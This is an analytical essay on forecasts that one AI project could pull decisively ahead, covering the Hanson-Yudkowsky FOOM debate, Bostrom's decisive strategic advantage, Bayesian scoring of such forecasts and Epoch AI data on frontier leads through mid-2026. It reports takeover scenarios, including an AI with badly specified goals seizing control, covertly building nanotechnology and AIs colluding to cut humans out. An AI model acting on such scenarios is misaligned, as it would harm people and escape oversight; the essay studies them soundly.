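# Which premises behind forecasts of a decisive AI lead failed and which remain untested

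## The forecast that one AI project would pull decisively ahead

Since 2008 a small group of writers has argued over whether one artificial intelligence project could get so far ahead that nobody could catch it or stop it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who works on the dangers of machines smarter than people, argued that it could. In 2014 Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the outcome its usual name, a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. The economist Robin Hanson thought it very unlikely and debated Yudkowsky at length. The leading AI developers have so far stayed within months of one another, so it matters exactly what the forecast was.

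The argument began before anyone knew what kind of AI would work. Today's leading systems are large neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Developers train a network by running it over enormous amounts of text and other data while an automatic procedure adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce its errors. The number of arithmetic operations this takes is the model's training compute. Developers can get a better model by using more compute or by finding a better method, and researchers express the gain from a better method as a compute multiplier. If a new technique lets a run of 10²⁵ operations match a model that would have needed 3 × 10²⁵ with the old technique, the compute multiplier is three.

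A frontier model is one whose general capability is at or near the highest that any developer has reached at the time. Some developers release finished models as open-weight models, publishing the weights so that anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access.

### Good's intelligence explosion

The idea behind the forecast long predates the debate. In 1965 the British mathematician Irving John Good published "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* reproduces part of the passage. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better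 machines than people can, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. In the longer extract that Gizmodo printed, he adds that human intelligence would be "left far behind" and that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

Good's passage does not cover rival projects or how long the explosion would take, and Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about both. Neither disputed that Good had the idea first. When Hanson seemed to credit Yudkowsky with it, Yudkowsky replied that he was hardly its inventor. Yudkowsky's 2013 technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, opens with Good's paragraph and has a section on the difference between local and distributed explosions.

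### The 2008 debate

Hanson, of George Mason University, and Yudkowsky, of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, argued through November and December 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. Carl Shulman and James Miller contributed guest posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts and includes the transcript of a live debate from 2011.

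Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, with a set of tools that are useful for improving one another. It plans to put them through a rapid burst of mutual improvement, keep the main gains in-house, and reveal itself only when its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build better computer tools, and whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools take thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AI minds was a reasonable worry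 if UberTool was not.

Yudkowsky replied that whether a project can pull ahead depends on how much of its own progress it produces. A firm that produces 1% of the advances it uses, and gets 50% better at producing them, speeds up overall by only half a percent, because the other 99% still arrives at the outside world's pace. On this account, Engelbart could never have pulled away, because his tools helped people type up their ideas but did little to help with the hard thinking. An AI that took over more and more of that thinking could pull away, since each gain would apply to a larger share of the work.

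By Hanson's account, he and Yudkowsky ended up disagreeing most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put that chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

### What Yudkowsky meant by FOOM

Yudkowsky called that jump FOOM. On 1 December 2008 he defined it as a fast and local increase in capability, which he expected at some point in the development of AI. "Fast" meant on a timescale of "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". The AI would end up far smarter than anything else and could quickly produce technology that would take people decades, probably including molecular nanotechnology (machinery that builds things atom by atom). "Local" meant that the jump would happen inside one system while the rest of the world carried on much as before. Most critics, he noted, objected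 to "fast", but Hanson objected to "local".

Ten days later, in a list of his positions, Yudkowsky wrote that the core of the argument would hold even if FOOM took two years. He also expected that programmers would first need a long time to get the AI to the point where it could improve itself strongly, and in an exchange with Hanson he allowed some number of years for this.

Yudkowsky explained the mechanism with a bond that pays a fixed sum of interest each year. If the owner spends the interest, the total received grows in a straight line, y = mt. If the owner uses it to buy more bonds, growth depends on how much has already accumulated, dy/dt = my, and the total grows exponentially, y = e^(mt). In his view, people had built up science and technology with brains whose design hardly changed. He thought an AI that rewrote its own thinking algorithms would feed its output back into the system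 that produced it, so past growth curves would be no guide.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about what follows from this. Yudkowsky thought that such a loop would almost always either fizzle out or explode, because steady growth would require an implausibly exact balance of diminishing returns. The loop fizzles when each improvement makes too little further improvement possible, as with a program that optimises its own code once, runs faster and has nothing left to optimise. He added that nobody could solve equations like these to describe a self-improving AI, and he stuck to qualitative predictions. Hanson found the growth mathematics unpersuasive. He wrote that many factors usually speed one another up at once, yet the result still tends to be ordinary exponential growth. In his view, anyone can get an explosion on paper by picking two factors that help each other and leaving out everything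 else.

### Hanson's picture of an economy improving together

Hanson agreed that machine intelligence would have an almost unprecedented impact and would more likely than not arrive within a century, but he doubted that one project would capture all the resulting economic growth. He thought historical trends pointed to a coming change in which the world economy would grow a hundred to a thousand times faster, though he expected software copies of human brains to come before hand-written AI.

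Yudkowsky tried to describe the rival view as he understood it. Many AIs would each be at or above human level in their own specialty, but none would be more capable overall than a single person. They would trade knowledge and skills. The AIs, their owners and the surrounding economy would go through a collective FOOM, which would look like ordinary compound growth with a much shorter doubling time. Yudkowsky warned that this might be a straw man.

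Hanson's own version, four days later, rests on a distinction between a system's architecture (its most important and least modular features) and its content (its many small modular features). He imagined a large community of AI developers with real customers, who mostly keep to common standards and share content, and whose systems improve chiefly by accumulating more of it. The AI sector as a whole might then grow very quickly, but it is hard to see how any one project could get vastly ahead.

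He therefore concluded that the dispute depended on how much architecture matters and how fast people can find architectural insights. Twenty successive insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness (roughly a compute multiplier of two in today's terms), would multiply its power by about a million, which he thought was nowhere near enough. He estimated that an AI would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude to go from unimportant to able to take over the world. Yudkowsky rejected that figure, at least for growth within a single week. He expected two to six orders of magnitude between the critical point and nanotechnology, with more after that.

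Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed more about what determines the size of a lead than the rest of their exchange suggests. Early on, Hanson had listed factors that decide how far the best competitor in a field gets ahead of the others. A few crucial design choices widen the gap, as do early wins that make later wins easier, while information leaks and shared standards narrow it. Hanson wrote that our form of life seems to have wiped out every other, whereas farming and industry spread much more evenly, mainly because information had come to leak more easily. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He said he put most of his attention on recursivity and on the advantages that accumulate.

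### Bostrom and the decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom brought the question to a far larger readership in 2014 with *Superintelligence*. In the fifth chapter, he asks whether one project will get far enough ahead to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and his answer depends largely on how the gap between projects compares with the speed of the takeoff. This made the forecast less dependent on Yudkowsky's theory of minds, because a reader who doubted the claims about deep insights could still ask how long the takeoff would last and how far behind the second project would be.

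In a 2006 paper, Bostrom defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making body at the highest level. This could be an AI or a world government with its own military. A project with a decisive strategic advantage could become or create a singleton, but might choose not to.

### The six premises

Hanson complained repeatedly that he could not find the core argument, and he wrote several summaries of it himself, which Yudkowsky accepted only in part. Put together from Yudkowsky's own statements and from the points Hanson attacked, the case has six premises:

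1. A few deep insights, more than a great mass of accumulated detail, make the difference between weak AI and powerful AI.
2. A small team can find those insights and build the system.
3. The team's advances stay inside the project, because it keeps them secret or because its rivals cannot use them.
4. Once an AI passes some threshold of ability it improves itself very fast, over hours or weeks and at most a couple of years.
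5. The rewards of being first compound. Each advance helps the leader to make the next one, so a small early lead widens.
6. The leader can turn its lead into a decisive strategic advantage.

Yudkowsky's first premise was that intelligence is mostly about architecture, and that architecture is "mostly about deep insights". By an insight he meant knowledge that makes a wide range of problems much easier to solve, as calculus did for physics. His second premise was that a well-designed mind would need little data and computation, so that a small pool of programmers acting as its teachers, and later a large pool of online data, would be enough. Elsewhere he framed the question as whether a "brain in a box in a basement" could outrun human society.

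Yudkowsky gave two grounds for the third premise. He argued at length that AI projects in 2008 used such different designs that one system could not absorb what another had learned, and that an improvement to one program's code was of little use to another. His other ground was that a project could keep its progress secret. Hanson pointed out that if a two-year FOOM became visible after one year, the world would have a year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a secret for two years was difficult but hardly unheard of.

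Yudkowsky's worked examples for the fifth premise concern nanotechnology and brain copies, and he left AI, the harder case, for later. In one example, a country gets working copies of human researchers one day before its rivals. The copies run ten thousand times faster than people, so an hour gives them about a year of work, which they spend on making themselves faster. At a hundred thousand times human speed, the next hour gives them ten years. Yudkowsky said he did not believe in this scenario, but he used it to show that races become less stable as competitors produce more of their own inputs.

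The sixth premise is seldom stated separately. Yudkowsky did raise it for nanotechnology, saying that a group that had self-replicating factories a week before everyone else would still need weapons or surveillance systems, and time to design them. For AI, the premise is built into the definition of FOOM, since an AI that has gone FOOM probably already has nanotechnology. Hanson questioned this step. He doubted that an AI that had done nothing visible beyond ordering a few proteins by mail could build an industry more powerful than the rest of the world's. Yudkowsky replied that ribosomes, the protein-building machinery of living cells, are already fairly general factories that can copy themselves.

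### Which premises support each other

Some of the premises depend on others. If a few insights matter most, then headcount and money matter less, and a small team becomes more plausible as the leader. If self-improvement is fast, a project doesn't need to keep its secrets for long. A FOOM that takes a week requires only a week of security. Fast self-improvement is also the strongest source of compounding, and it makes the last step easier because the final gap is much larger. Compounding in turn requires that advances stay with the project that made them, since an improvement that reaches every rival within days speeds up the whole field without changing the order.

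Other premises could be replaced without abandoning the forecast. The clearest example is the premise that the leading project would be a small team, which two contributors to the debate did not assume. Miller expected governments to put trillions of dollars into crash programmes once it became obvious that cheap human-level machines were coming, and he worried about a race between the American and Chinese militaries. Shulman doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would leave such a technology to a private firm. A vast state project could pull ahead as a small team could, provided its advances stayed inside it and kept building on one another.

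The forecast could also do without deep insights, at least as a cause of rapid self-improvement. On 9 December 2008 Yudkowsky gave three main reasons to expect a sudden takeoff. The first was the feedback loop of self-improvement. The second was the steep rise in ability from chimpanzees to humans despite their similar brains, which suggested to him that returns do not diminish over that range. The third was hardware, since a human has about four times the brain volume of a chimpanzee, while an AI might suddenly acquire a thousand times its previous computing power. He called these reasons "to some extent disjunctive", because a sudden takeoff could still happen if only one of them were true. His remark applies only to the reasons for the fourth premise, not to the other five premises, so a reader who took the whole case to be a set of independent alternatives would overrate it.

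How much weight each premise bears also depends on the kind of technology. Replying to Hanson, Yudkowsky distinguished three possibilities, and in Hanson and Yudkowsky they come as near as anything to a map of the whole dispute:

| Kind of technology | If participants share advances | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth | Nobody takes all | Nobody takes all |
| Somewhat steep | The front-runner controls only a small part of progress and cannot dominate | One participant pulls ahead through compound growth and dominates |
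| Upward cliffs, or progress that is hard to share | One participant may still make the next discovery and gain the option of taking over | The same, with less to prevent it |

He thought nanotechnology probably belonged in the middle row and AI in the bottom one. The argument in the middle row depends on secrecy and compounding, and does not require rapid self-improvement. In the bottom row, a sudden jump is enough to give one project a decisive lead, even after a long record of openness.

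### Far ahead, or able to dominate

The forecast of a decisive lead can mean two things. The milder forecast is that a single project will get far ahead of every other in capability. This requires advances that don't spread to other projects, and either rapid self-improvement or strong compounding. The stronger forecast is that the project will then be able to dominate the world, which also requires the sixth premise to hold. The nanotechnology example shows how the first could come true without the second, since a group might be a full week ahead in the most important technology on Earth and still lack the weapons designs, or the time, to exploit its lead.

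Even the stronger forecast is about what a project could do. Yudkowsky insisted on this when Hanson described Yudkowsky's scenario as "total war". He wrote that a winner-take-all technology tends to leave a single party with the option of becoming a singleton, but what the party then does depends on its goals. He expected an AI with badly specified goals to take the option, because the whole universe is worth more to it than the gains from trade. He thought that by default the AI itself would win, and the people who built it would lose along with everybody else.

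Yudkowsky also thought that humanity would be in trouble even if no project ever pulled ahead. If many AIs traded improvements with one another, people still could not install those improvements in their brains, and the AIs as a group would leave people behind. He thought the AIs would then find it easy to agree on cutting humans out. Hanson replied that AIs would rely on property rights and other institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and would not want to endanger those institutions by exterminating people.

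## How a failed premise differs from one whose conditions never arose

Most of the six premises behind the forecast of a decisive lead are conditional forecasts that if A happens, B will follow. The condition is explicit in the fourth premise, that if an AI passes some threshold of ability, it will improve itself very fast. It is easier to miss in others, such as the premise that the rewards of being first compound, which matters most once a leader's own output makes up a large share of what it needs for its next advance. Several AI developers are running close together in December 2026, and whether that counts against a premise depends on whether its condition has been met.

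Suppose an engineer warns that a town's flood wall will give way if the river rises above five metres. If the river rises to six metres and stays there for a week, and the wall holds, the forecast is refuted, because its condition was met and the predicted result did not follow. If the river never gets past three metres, the forecast is untriggered, because the wall would be standing whether or not the engineer was right. If the river passed five metres this morning and is still rising, and water has begun to seep out at the foot of the wall, the forecast is partly triggered, and the town can't yet tell whether the wall will hold.

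Two other verdicts are possible. If the wall breaks at five and a half metres, the forecast has come true, though the wall may have broken for a reason the engineer never thought of. If she said only that the wall would struggle in a serious flood, her forecast is too vague to score, because people could argue afterwards that almost any wet autumn had confirmed it.

A forecast whose conditions never arose can still lose credibility. The engineer's forecast presumably rests on a theory about the wall. If her theory is that the wall stands on soft clay, she should also expect a little seepage at three metres. If the wall is dry at three metres, her forecast about five metres hasn't been refuted, but there is reason to trust her theory less. How much less depends on how strongly the theory led her to expect seepage.

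### How far early rivalry should lower belief in a later breakaway

A reader might give a 30% probability to the hypothesis that one project will pull decisively ahead once AI automates AI research, and 70% to the hypothesis that no project will. Suppose the reader then sees several years of close rivalry between developers before AI has automated research. Those years cannot refute the first hypothesis, which is about what happens afterwards. They lower its probability below 30% only if close rivalry was less likely under the first hypothesis than under the second.

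Suppose it did, somewhat. Whatever would let one project run away later might well have started to show earlier, so the hypothesis gave close rivalry a 60% chance, while its rival gave it 90%. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the chance that hypothesis gave to what happened, and then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

- One project pulls ahead: 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18
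- No project pulls ahead: 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63
- New belief that one project pulls ahead: 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.63) ≈ 22%

A second reader assigns the 30% to a more detailed story, in which a small team working in secret gets there first and then pulls ahead. If a few people with the right idea could do this, large budgets should not have mattered much, and it would be surprising for several big, well-known developers to set the pace together for years. Suppose that outcome had a 10% chance under this story. The first product is now 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03, and the reader's belief falls to 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.63), or about 4.5%.

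Statisticians call the ratio of the two chances a Bayes factor. Here it is 60/90, or two thirds, for the first reader and 10/90, or one ninth, for the second. Bayesian Spectacles' *The Single Most Prevalent Misinterpretation of Bayes' Rule* explains that the factor gives only how far the data should shift an opinion, and that where the opinion ends up also depends on where it started. Both readers started at odds of 3 to 7, so the first ends at 2 to 7 and the second at 1 to 21.

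The second reader loses much more confidence because the detailed story included a strong claim about the years before automation, which everyone has now seen. The first hypothesis was compatible with almost any history of those years, so what happened is little evidence for or against it.

The second reader's 30% was too high to begin with, unless that reader thought nobody else could pull ahead, because a small secret team pulling ahead is only one way for a project to pull ahead. Someone who gives the broad hypothesis 30% has to divide that figure, perhaps into 10% for a small secret team and 20% for a large, well-known developer. If close rivalry in the early years had a 10% chance under the small-team hypothesis and an 85% chance under the large-developer one, the average over the whole 30% is still 60%, so the total still falls to 22%. But the small secret team drops from 10% to about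 1%, while the large developer goes from 20% to 21%. The early years can therefore nearly rule out the picture from 2008 and leave a breakaway by a large company about as likely as before.

In practice, the hard part is estimating the 60%. Max H (2024), in *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding*, argues that a person has to be able to imagine in detail a world where the hypothesis is true before saying how likely an observation would be in it. Max H thinks many people, including some who proposed the main models of how advanced AI will arrive, cannot do this for those models. Max H also warns against counting the same evidence twice. Suppose the first reader treated each of five years of close rivalry as new evidence with a Bayes factor of two thirds. The combined factor would be about 0.13, and belief would drop from 30% to about 5%. That would be a mistake if a close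 race this year makes a close race next year likely under both hypotheses, because the later years would then add little new evidence.

### Scoring the 2008 debate

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, is the most careful attempt to score the original debate. To avoid picking out unusually good or bad predictions, 1a3orn used only one document, the 700-page volume by Hanson and Yudkowsky. The post scores only predictions on which strong evidence had since arrived, mostly ones that the two men had affirmed more than once. It phrases each prediction so that Yudkowsky affirms it and Hanson denies it, then rules against the person whose view made the actual outcome seem less likely, which amounts to a Bayes factor without numbers.

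| Prediction, as Yudkowsky would affirm it | Who did better, according to 1a3orn |
|---|---|
| Cyc, a huge database of facts entered by hand, is not a promising route to machine intelligence | Yudkowsky, clearly |
| AI will come before software copies of human brains | Yudkowsky, by a small margin, because both men gave very wide ranges of dates |
| AIs will not easily exchange what they have learned | Hanson |
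| Improvements to one AI project generally won't help another much | Hanson |
| Algorithms matter much more than compute | Hanson |
| Human knowledge is unimportant compared with the right architecture | Neither can claim it |
| Simple architectures will generalise very well | Yudkowsky probably did not predict this |

1a3orn concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better, and could see a case for anything from a tie to a large win for Hanson. Giving the Cyc prediction a lot of weight might make it a tie, but 1a3orn thought it would be odd not to count compute as a little more important.

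The last two rows depend heavily on interpretation. Yudkowsky took AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned superhuman Go without studying any human games, as evidence that accumulated human knowledge is dispensable. But developers trained GPT-4 on a large share of everything people have written. 1a3orn would lean slightly towards Hanson if language models turn out to matter more for general intelligence than game-playing programs, and perhaps towards Yudkowsky if they do not. On simple architectures, Yudkowsky later recalled arguing to Hanson that humans have no special part of the brain for designing cars. 1a3orn searched the volume for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and could not find the argument. The nearest claim there is that a few insights separate weak AI from human-level AI, but a system built on those insights need not be simple.

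All seven items concern things that could happen or at least become fairly clear before any AI was much smarter than people. They bear mostly on the premises about insights and about advances staying inside one project. None tests whether an AI past some threshold would improve itself within weeks, because no such AI existed in 2023. Hanson's better score is a reason to trust his general way of thinking more, and so to lower the odds on FOOM somewhat, but it doesn't refute FOOM.

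### Objections to the scoring

Zack M. Davis had objected to this kind of exercise a year earlier, in the comments on Jotto999's *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022). Davis thought that judging whose worldview was "less surprised" is too subjective when neither side made a specific prediction, because explaining afterwards why events fit your view is hardly more difficult than arguing for the view in the first place. A later reviewer of *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* distinguished the skill of forecasters from that of astrologers, who write things that readers will later take for correct predictions. The reviewer suggested that a prediction may have been astrology if people still seriously dispute how it came out after its time has passed.

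The comments contain such disputes. One reader would have given Yudkowsky the item on exchanging learned content, because developers mostly train each new system from scratch and reuse little of the old one. The same reader would have given Hanson the item on human knowledge, which 1a3orn left open. Another reader thought 1a3orn had been too kind to Hanson throughout. Hanson admired Cyc because he expected intelligence to require a great deal of separately built skill and knowledge, and on that view large neural networks shouldn't have worked nearly as well as they did.

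Davis supports this last complaint with two quotations from Hanson. In the first, Hanson predicted that AIs able to use Cyc's database would come well before AIs able to use ordinary human writing, but language models learned to use ordinary writing first. In the second, he called it "pure fantasy" that feeding raw data into the right architecture could produce human-level intelligence. The first prediction is more specific than most of the items in the table, and it plainly failed. A scorer who built the list around statements like it would get a better result for Yudkowsky.

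Weighting the items is also a problem. Of the five items that 1a3orn found fairly easy to call, Hanson won three. But two of those three, on exchanging learned content and on sharing improvements, depended on whether AI architectures would stay as varied as they were in 2008, and 1a3orn describes one as mirroring the other. By Max H's rule about double-counting, they should count as little more than one item. Hanson's lead among the easy items then mostly disappears, and the overall verdict depends on how much more the compute item matters than the Cyc item.

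Some of the evidence has changed since 2023. The commenter who wanted to score the item on human knowledge for Hanson argued that the most useful AI systems imitated human experts and mostly produced no new knowledge. In 2025 two systems based on language models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which takes more than copying known solutions. This gives some support to Yudkowsky's belief that a well-designed mind could quickly go beyond accumulated human knowledge. It doesn't settle the item, because developers first trained these systems on an enormous quantity of human writing, and Hanson's point was that an AI would need to learn from what people already knew.

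### A condition that keeps moving into the future

The category of untriggered premises is open to abuse. The flood engineer could respond to every flood the wall survives by saying it wasn't the kind she meant. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, founders of the AI company Mechanize, accuse Yudkowsky of something similar. They argue that a theory of today's training methods is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems. They also say that Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares have responded to each apparent counterexample by saying that their theory was always compatible with it. They are disputing the claim that AI will end up with alien goals and kill everyone, and they have a commercial interest in that claim being wrong. But their complaint applies equally to forecasts of a decisive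 lead, because someone can always say that the real takeoff hasn't begun.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has argued with Yudkowsky for years about the speed of takeoff, tried to quantify how far the evidence so far favours slow takeoff over fast in a 2023 post in *paulfchristiano's Shortform*. On his own slow-takeoff view, general AI systems will earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. On the fast view they will earn less, and he generously set the range at $10 million to $10 trillion, which is six tenfold steps, each equally likely. He guessed that large general deep-learning systems were earning about $1 billion a year in 2023, so two of the six steps had already passed. A third of the fast view's probability was therefore on outcomes that had not happened, and the odds should shift towards the slow view by a factor of 3/2.

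Christiano compared it to two people predicting the end of the world. Alice thinks it will end at time 1, and Bob thinks it will end at a random moment between 0 and 1. Alice gives the world a probability of 1 of surviving to the halfway point, and Bob gives it a half, so if it does survive, the odds double in Alice's favour. Only the end itself could help Bob. Christiano thought evidence works this way for a view that allows almost anything until the last moment, and he complained that people who expected a fast takeoff would not acknowledge this evidence against their view.

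*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) puts annualised revenue in spring 2026 at more than $25 billion for OpenAI and $19–20 billion for Anthropic. Those two companies alone had covered about 3.6 of Christiano's six steps, which updates the factor in his calculation to about 2.5.

Steven Byrnes, who expects a fast takeoff from a kind of AI that nobody has built yet, replied to Christiano that this put words in his mouth. He argued that the law of conservation of energy does not predict the half-life of tritium, so it would be absurd to assign the law a very wide range of half-lives and then mark it down as the range narrowed. His belief in a fast takeoff likewise implied nothing about the revenue of language models, so he would estimate that from other things he knew. He also thought anyone could have expected an AI industry worth more than a billion dollars a year, since translation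 alone was supposedly a $60 billion industry and people had been using bad machine translation since the 1990s. An outcome that both sides would have predicted gives no reason to prefer either.

Christiano granted that people may hold any view about future AI that makes no claim about takeoff speed. But a claim that takeoff will be fast implies that earlier systems will not transform the world first, so some level of impact from those systems must count against it, even if the claim loses all its credibility between $1 trillion and $10 trillion of impact. Byrnes largely accepted this. He said he expected AI not to transform the world on the scale of the industrial revolution until it was importantly different from current language models, and he mostly expected those models to level off as assistants to capable people.

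Byrnes was right that the factor of 3/2 depended on a distribution he had never endorsed. But once he had said what limit he expected language models to reach, part of his view could be tested before anyone built the different kind of AI he had in mind. That part fails if language models go on to replace capable people rather than assist them. Such a result would do much less to weaken the claim that such an AI would take off quickly if someone builds it.

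### What a test has to settle beforehand

Yudkowsky's premise about rapid self-improvement is partly testable because he allowed FOOM at most two years. That limit is useful only if everyone can tell when the two years began, and he didn't say how to measure when an AI becomes capable of strong self-improvement.

A fair version of the forecast would name an observable starting point, such as AI systems doing a stated share of a developer's research without human help, or the developer's models improving faster by a stated amount. It would also say how large a lead should follow and how soon. A forecaster who says only that the leader will eventually be far ahead can explain away any result.

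The forecaster also has to give odds for what people will see before the starting point, such as the 60% and 90% in the earlier example. If nobody writes these figures down beforehand, each side can later choose ones that suit it. The forecaster also has to give odds for how long the trigger may take. If the forecaster gives an 80% chance that AI will automate research by 2035 and it has not, that counts against the forecast, even though nobody has tested what would follow from automation.

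The 2026 scorecard grades *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that AI would be able to do an AI researcher's work by 2027 and that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage in the 2030s. It marks three predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as pending, including the decisive advantage. Because Aschenbrenner gave dates, the pending predictions will eventually have to be graded. When a claim is ambiguous, the scorer uses the meaning a careful reader would have taken from it in 2024, rather than the one that is easiest to defend now.

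The scorer also decided in advance what would change a grade. The prediction marked wrong was that open-weight models would fade, and the scorer will reconsider it if they fall more than about 18 months behind the frontier for two generations in a row. Such a rule protects against scorers, as well as forecasters, who have become attached to a verdict. The scorer admits to another bias that the rule can't correct. The most concrete predictions are the easiest to grade, so any scorecard gives more weight to claims about quantities such as compute and spending than to claims about strategy and power, which may matter more.

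## Measuring a lead in months and in capability

A fair test of the forecast must specify how large a lead is expected, in either time or capability. A lead in time is the number of months a rival needs to build a model as good as the one the leader already has. A lead in capability is the gap between the two developers' best models on a single day, measured on some scale. Similarly, one runner can be 30 seconds or 150 metres ahead of another, and converting seconds to metres requires knowing how fast they are running. If both speed up and stay 30 seconds apart, the distance between them grows.

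Most published figures for leads in AI come from Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI progress, and its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single capability score.

### How the index works

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a way of marking the answers. It can't distinguish between models that all fail it or all pass it, so any one benchmark is useful for only a year or two. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines more than 50 benchmarks of varying difficulty and age, much as an IQ test combines answers to many kinds of question.

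For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that relates a model's general capability to the score it should get. In its simplest form the curve is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(c − d)))

where c is the model's capability, d is the difficulty of the benchmark and k is how steeply scores rise. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should get half marks. Nobody sets the difficulties by hand. Epoch AI estimates them together with the capabilities, using the fact that many models have taken overlapping sets of tests. If two models both score 60%, one on an easy benchmark and the other on a hard one, the second ends up with the higher index.

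The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set the scale by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, a score of 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150. In theory, a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, a measure from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, in hours a skilled person would need, that a model has a 50% chance of completing.

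A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. Developers may publish only their flattering results, so Epoch AI also uses scores from independent leaderboards and from tests it runs itself.

Converting a lead from months to points also requires knowing how fast the frontier is rising. Epoch AI took the best score at each date from December 2021 to December 2025 and fitted two straight lines that meet at a bend. In the best fit, the frontier rose 8.3 points a year (90% range 6 to 11) until 8 April 2024 and 15.5 points a year (13 to 18) after that, though the bend could lie anywhere between March 2023 and August 2024. The date roughly matches the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. In a separate fit by Epoch AI, the frontier has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September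 2024, compared with 6 for models without that training.

### First place since GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and it kept the top score on Epoch AI's index for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. From Claude 3 Opus to the end of June 2026, Epoch AI counts 17 leading models, which held the top score for a median of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 led the longest of these, at 98 days, followed by o1-mini at 96 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 84. The index has no public scores for models from before 2023, so an earlier model may have led for longer, though Epoch AI thinks this unlikely.

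GPT-4's lead lasted many months but was not especially large in points. Epoch AI scored GPT-4 at about 126 and Claude 2, which Anthropic released in July 2023, at about 119. That gap of about seven points rests on sparse data with wide error ranges. Claude 3 Opus later took first place by less than one point.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* takes the shorter stays at the top as a sign of much fiercer competition, and notes that the jumps from one leader to the next now come faster but are smaller. Competition is only part of the explanation. When the whole frontier moves twice as fast, a rival can close the same number of points in half the time. Developers also release models more often, and a model's stay ends even if the model that overtakes it comes from the same developer.

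Leads last much longer when counted by company rather than by model. When o1 replaced o1-mini in December 2024, first place stayed with OpenAI. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed o1 in late March 2025, but OpenAI retook the lead about three weeks later with o3 and kept it with o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro until Google DeepMind released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November. OpenAI therefore had the best released model for all but about three weeks of the 14 months between September 2024 and November 2025, more days in first place than GPT-4 had. The Decoder's statement that the lead changed hands 17 times is true of models but not of companies.

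OpenAI led for more than a year but was never far ahead. In February 2025 Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet came within 0.7 points of o1, and in July xAI's Grok 4 came within 1.4 points of o3-pro. At the fitted pace of 15.5 points a year, those margins equal about two weeks and one month of progress.

Some changes of leader also rest on score differences too small to mean much. Epoch AI counts any higher score as a new leader, whatever the error range. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 against 161.3 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, with ranges of about 158 to 169 and 158 to 170. Half a point more would have made Claude Fable 5 the eighteenth leader.

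Scores can also change after publication, because Epoch AI recalculates all of them whenever it adds models and benchmarks. GPT-5.5 Pro's score rose from 159.4 to 161.3 between two editions of the index in the first half of 2026 without any change to the model. Epoch AI says such shifts rarely reorder the models much, but they can change which model was first. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was two points behind Gemini 3 Pro in the scores Epoch AI used around the end of 2025, but is 0.3 points ahead in the mid-2026 scores.

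### Open-weight and Chinese models

Epoch AI also measured how far the best open-weight models were behind the best closed models between 1 January and 28 May 2026. The average lag was four months, and the average capability gap was 8 points, with a 90% range of 7 to 11. Epoch AI had earlier found an average lag of three months from January 2023 to October 2025.

Epoch AI found that Chinese models lagged the United States by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier in those years was American. The 14-month gap ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

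The lead fell from 14 months to about half that, while the gap in scores shrank by only about one point. Just before May 2024, the highest-scoring Chinese model, Yi-34B, was at 117.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo was at 127.3, a gap of about ten points. In December 2025, the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max was just under nine. The early scores are very uncertain, so the comparison is rough, but most of the fall in months seems to come from the frontier moving faster, so that a gap of ten points now amounts to fewer months.

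### Why eight points took only four months

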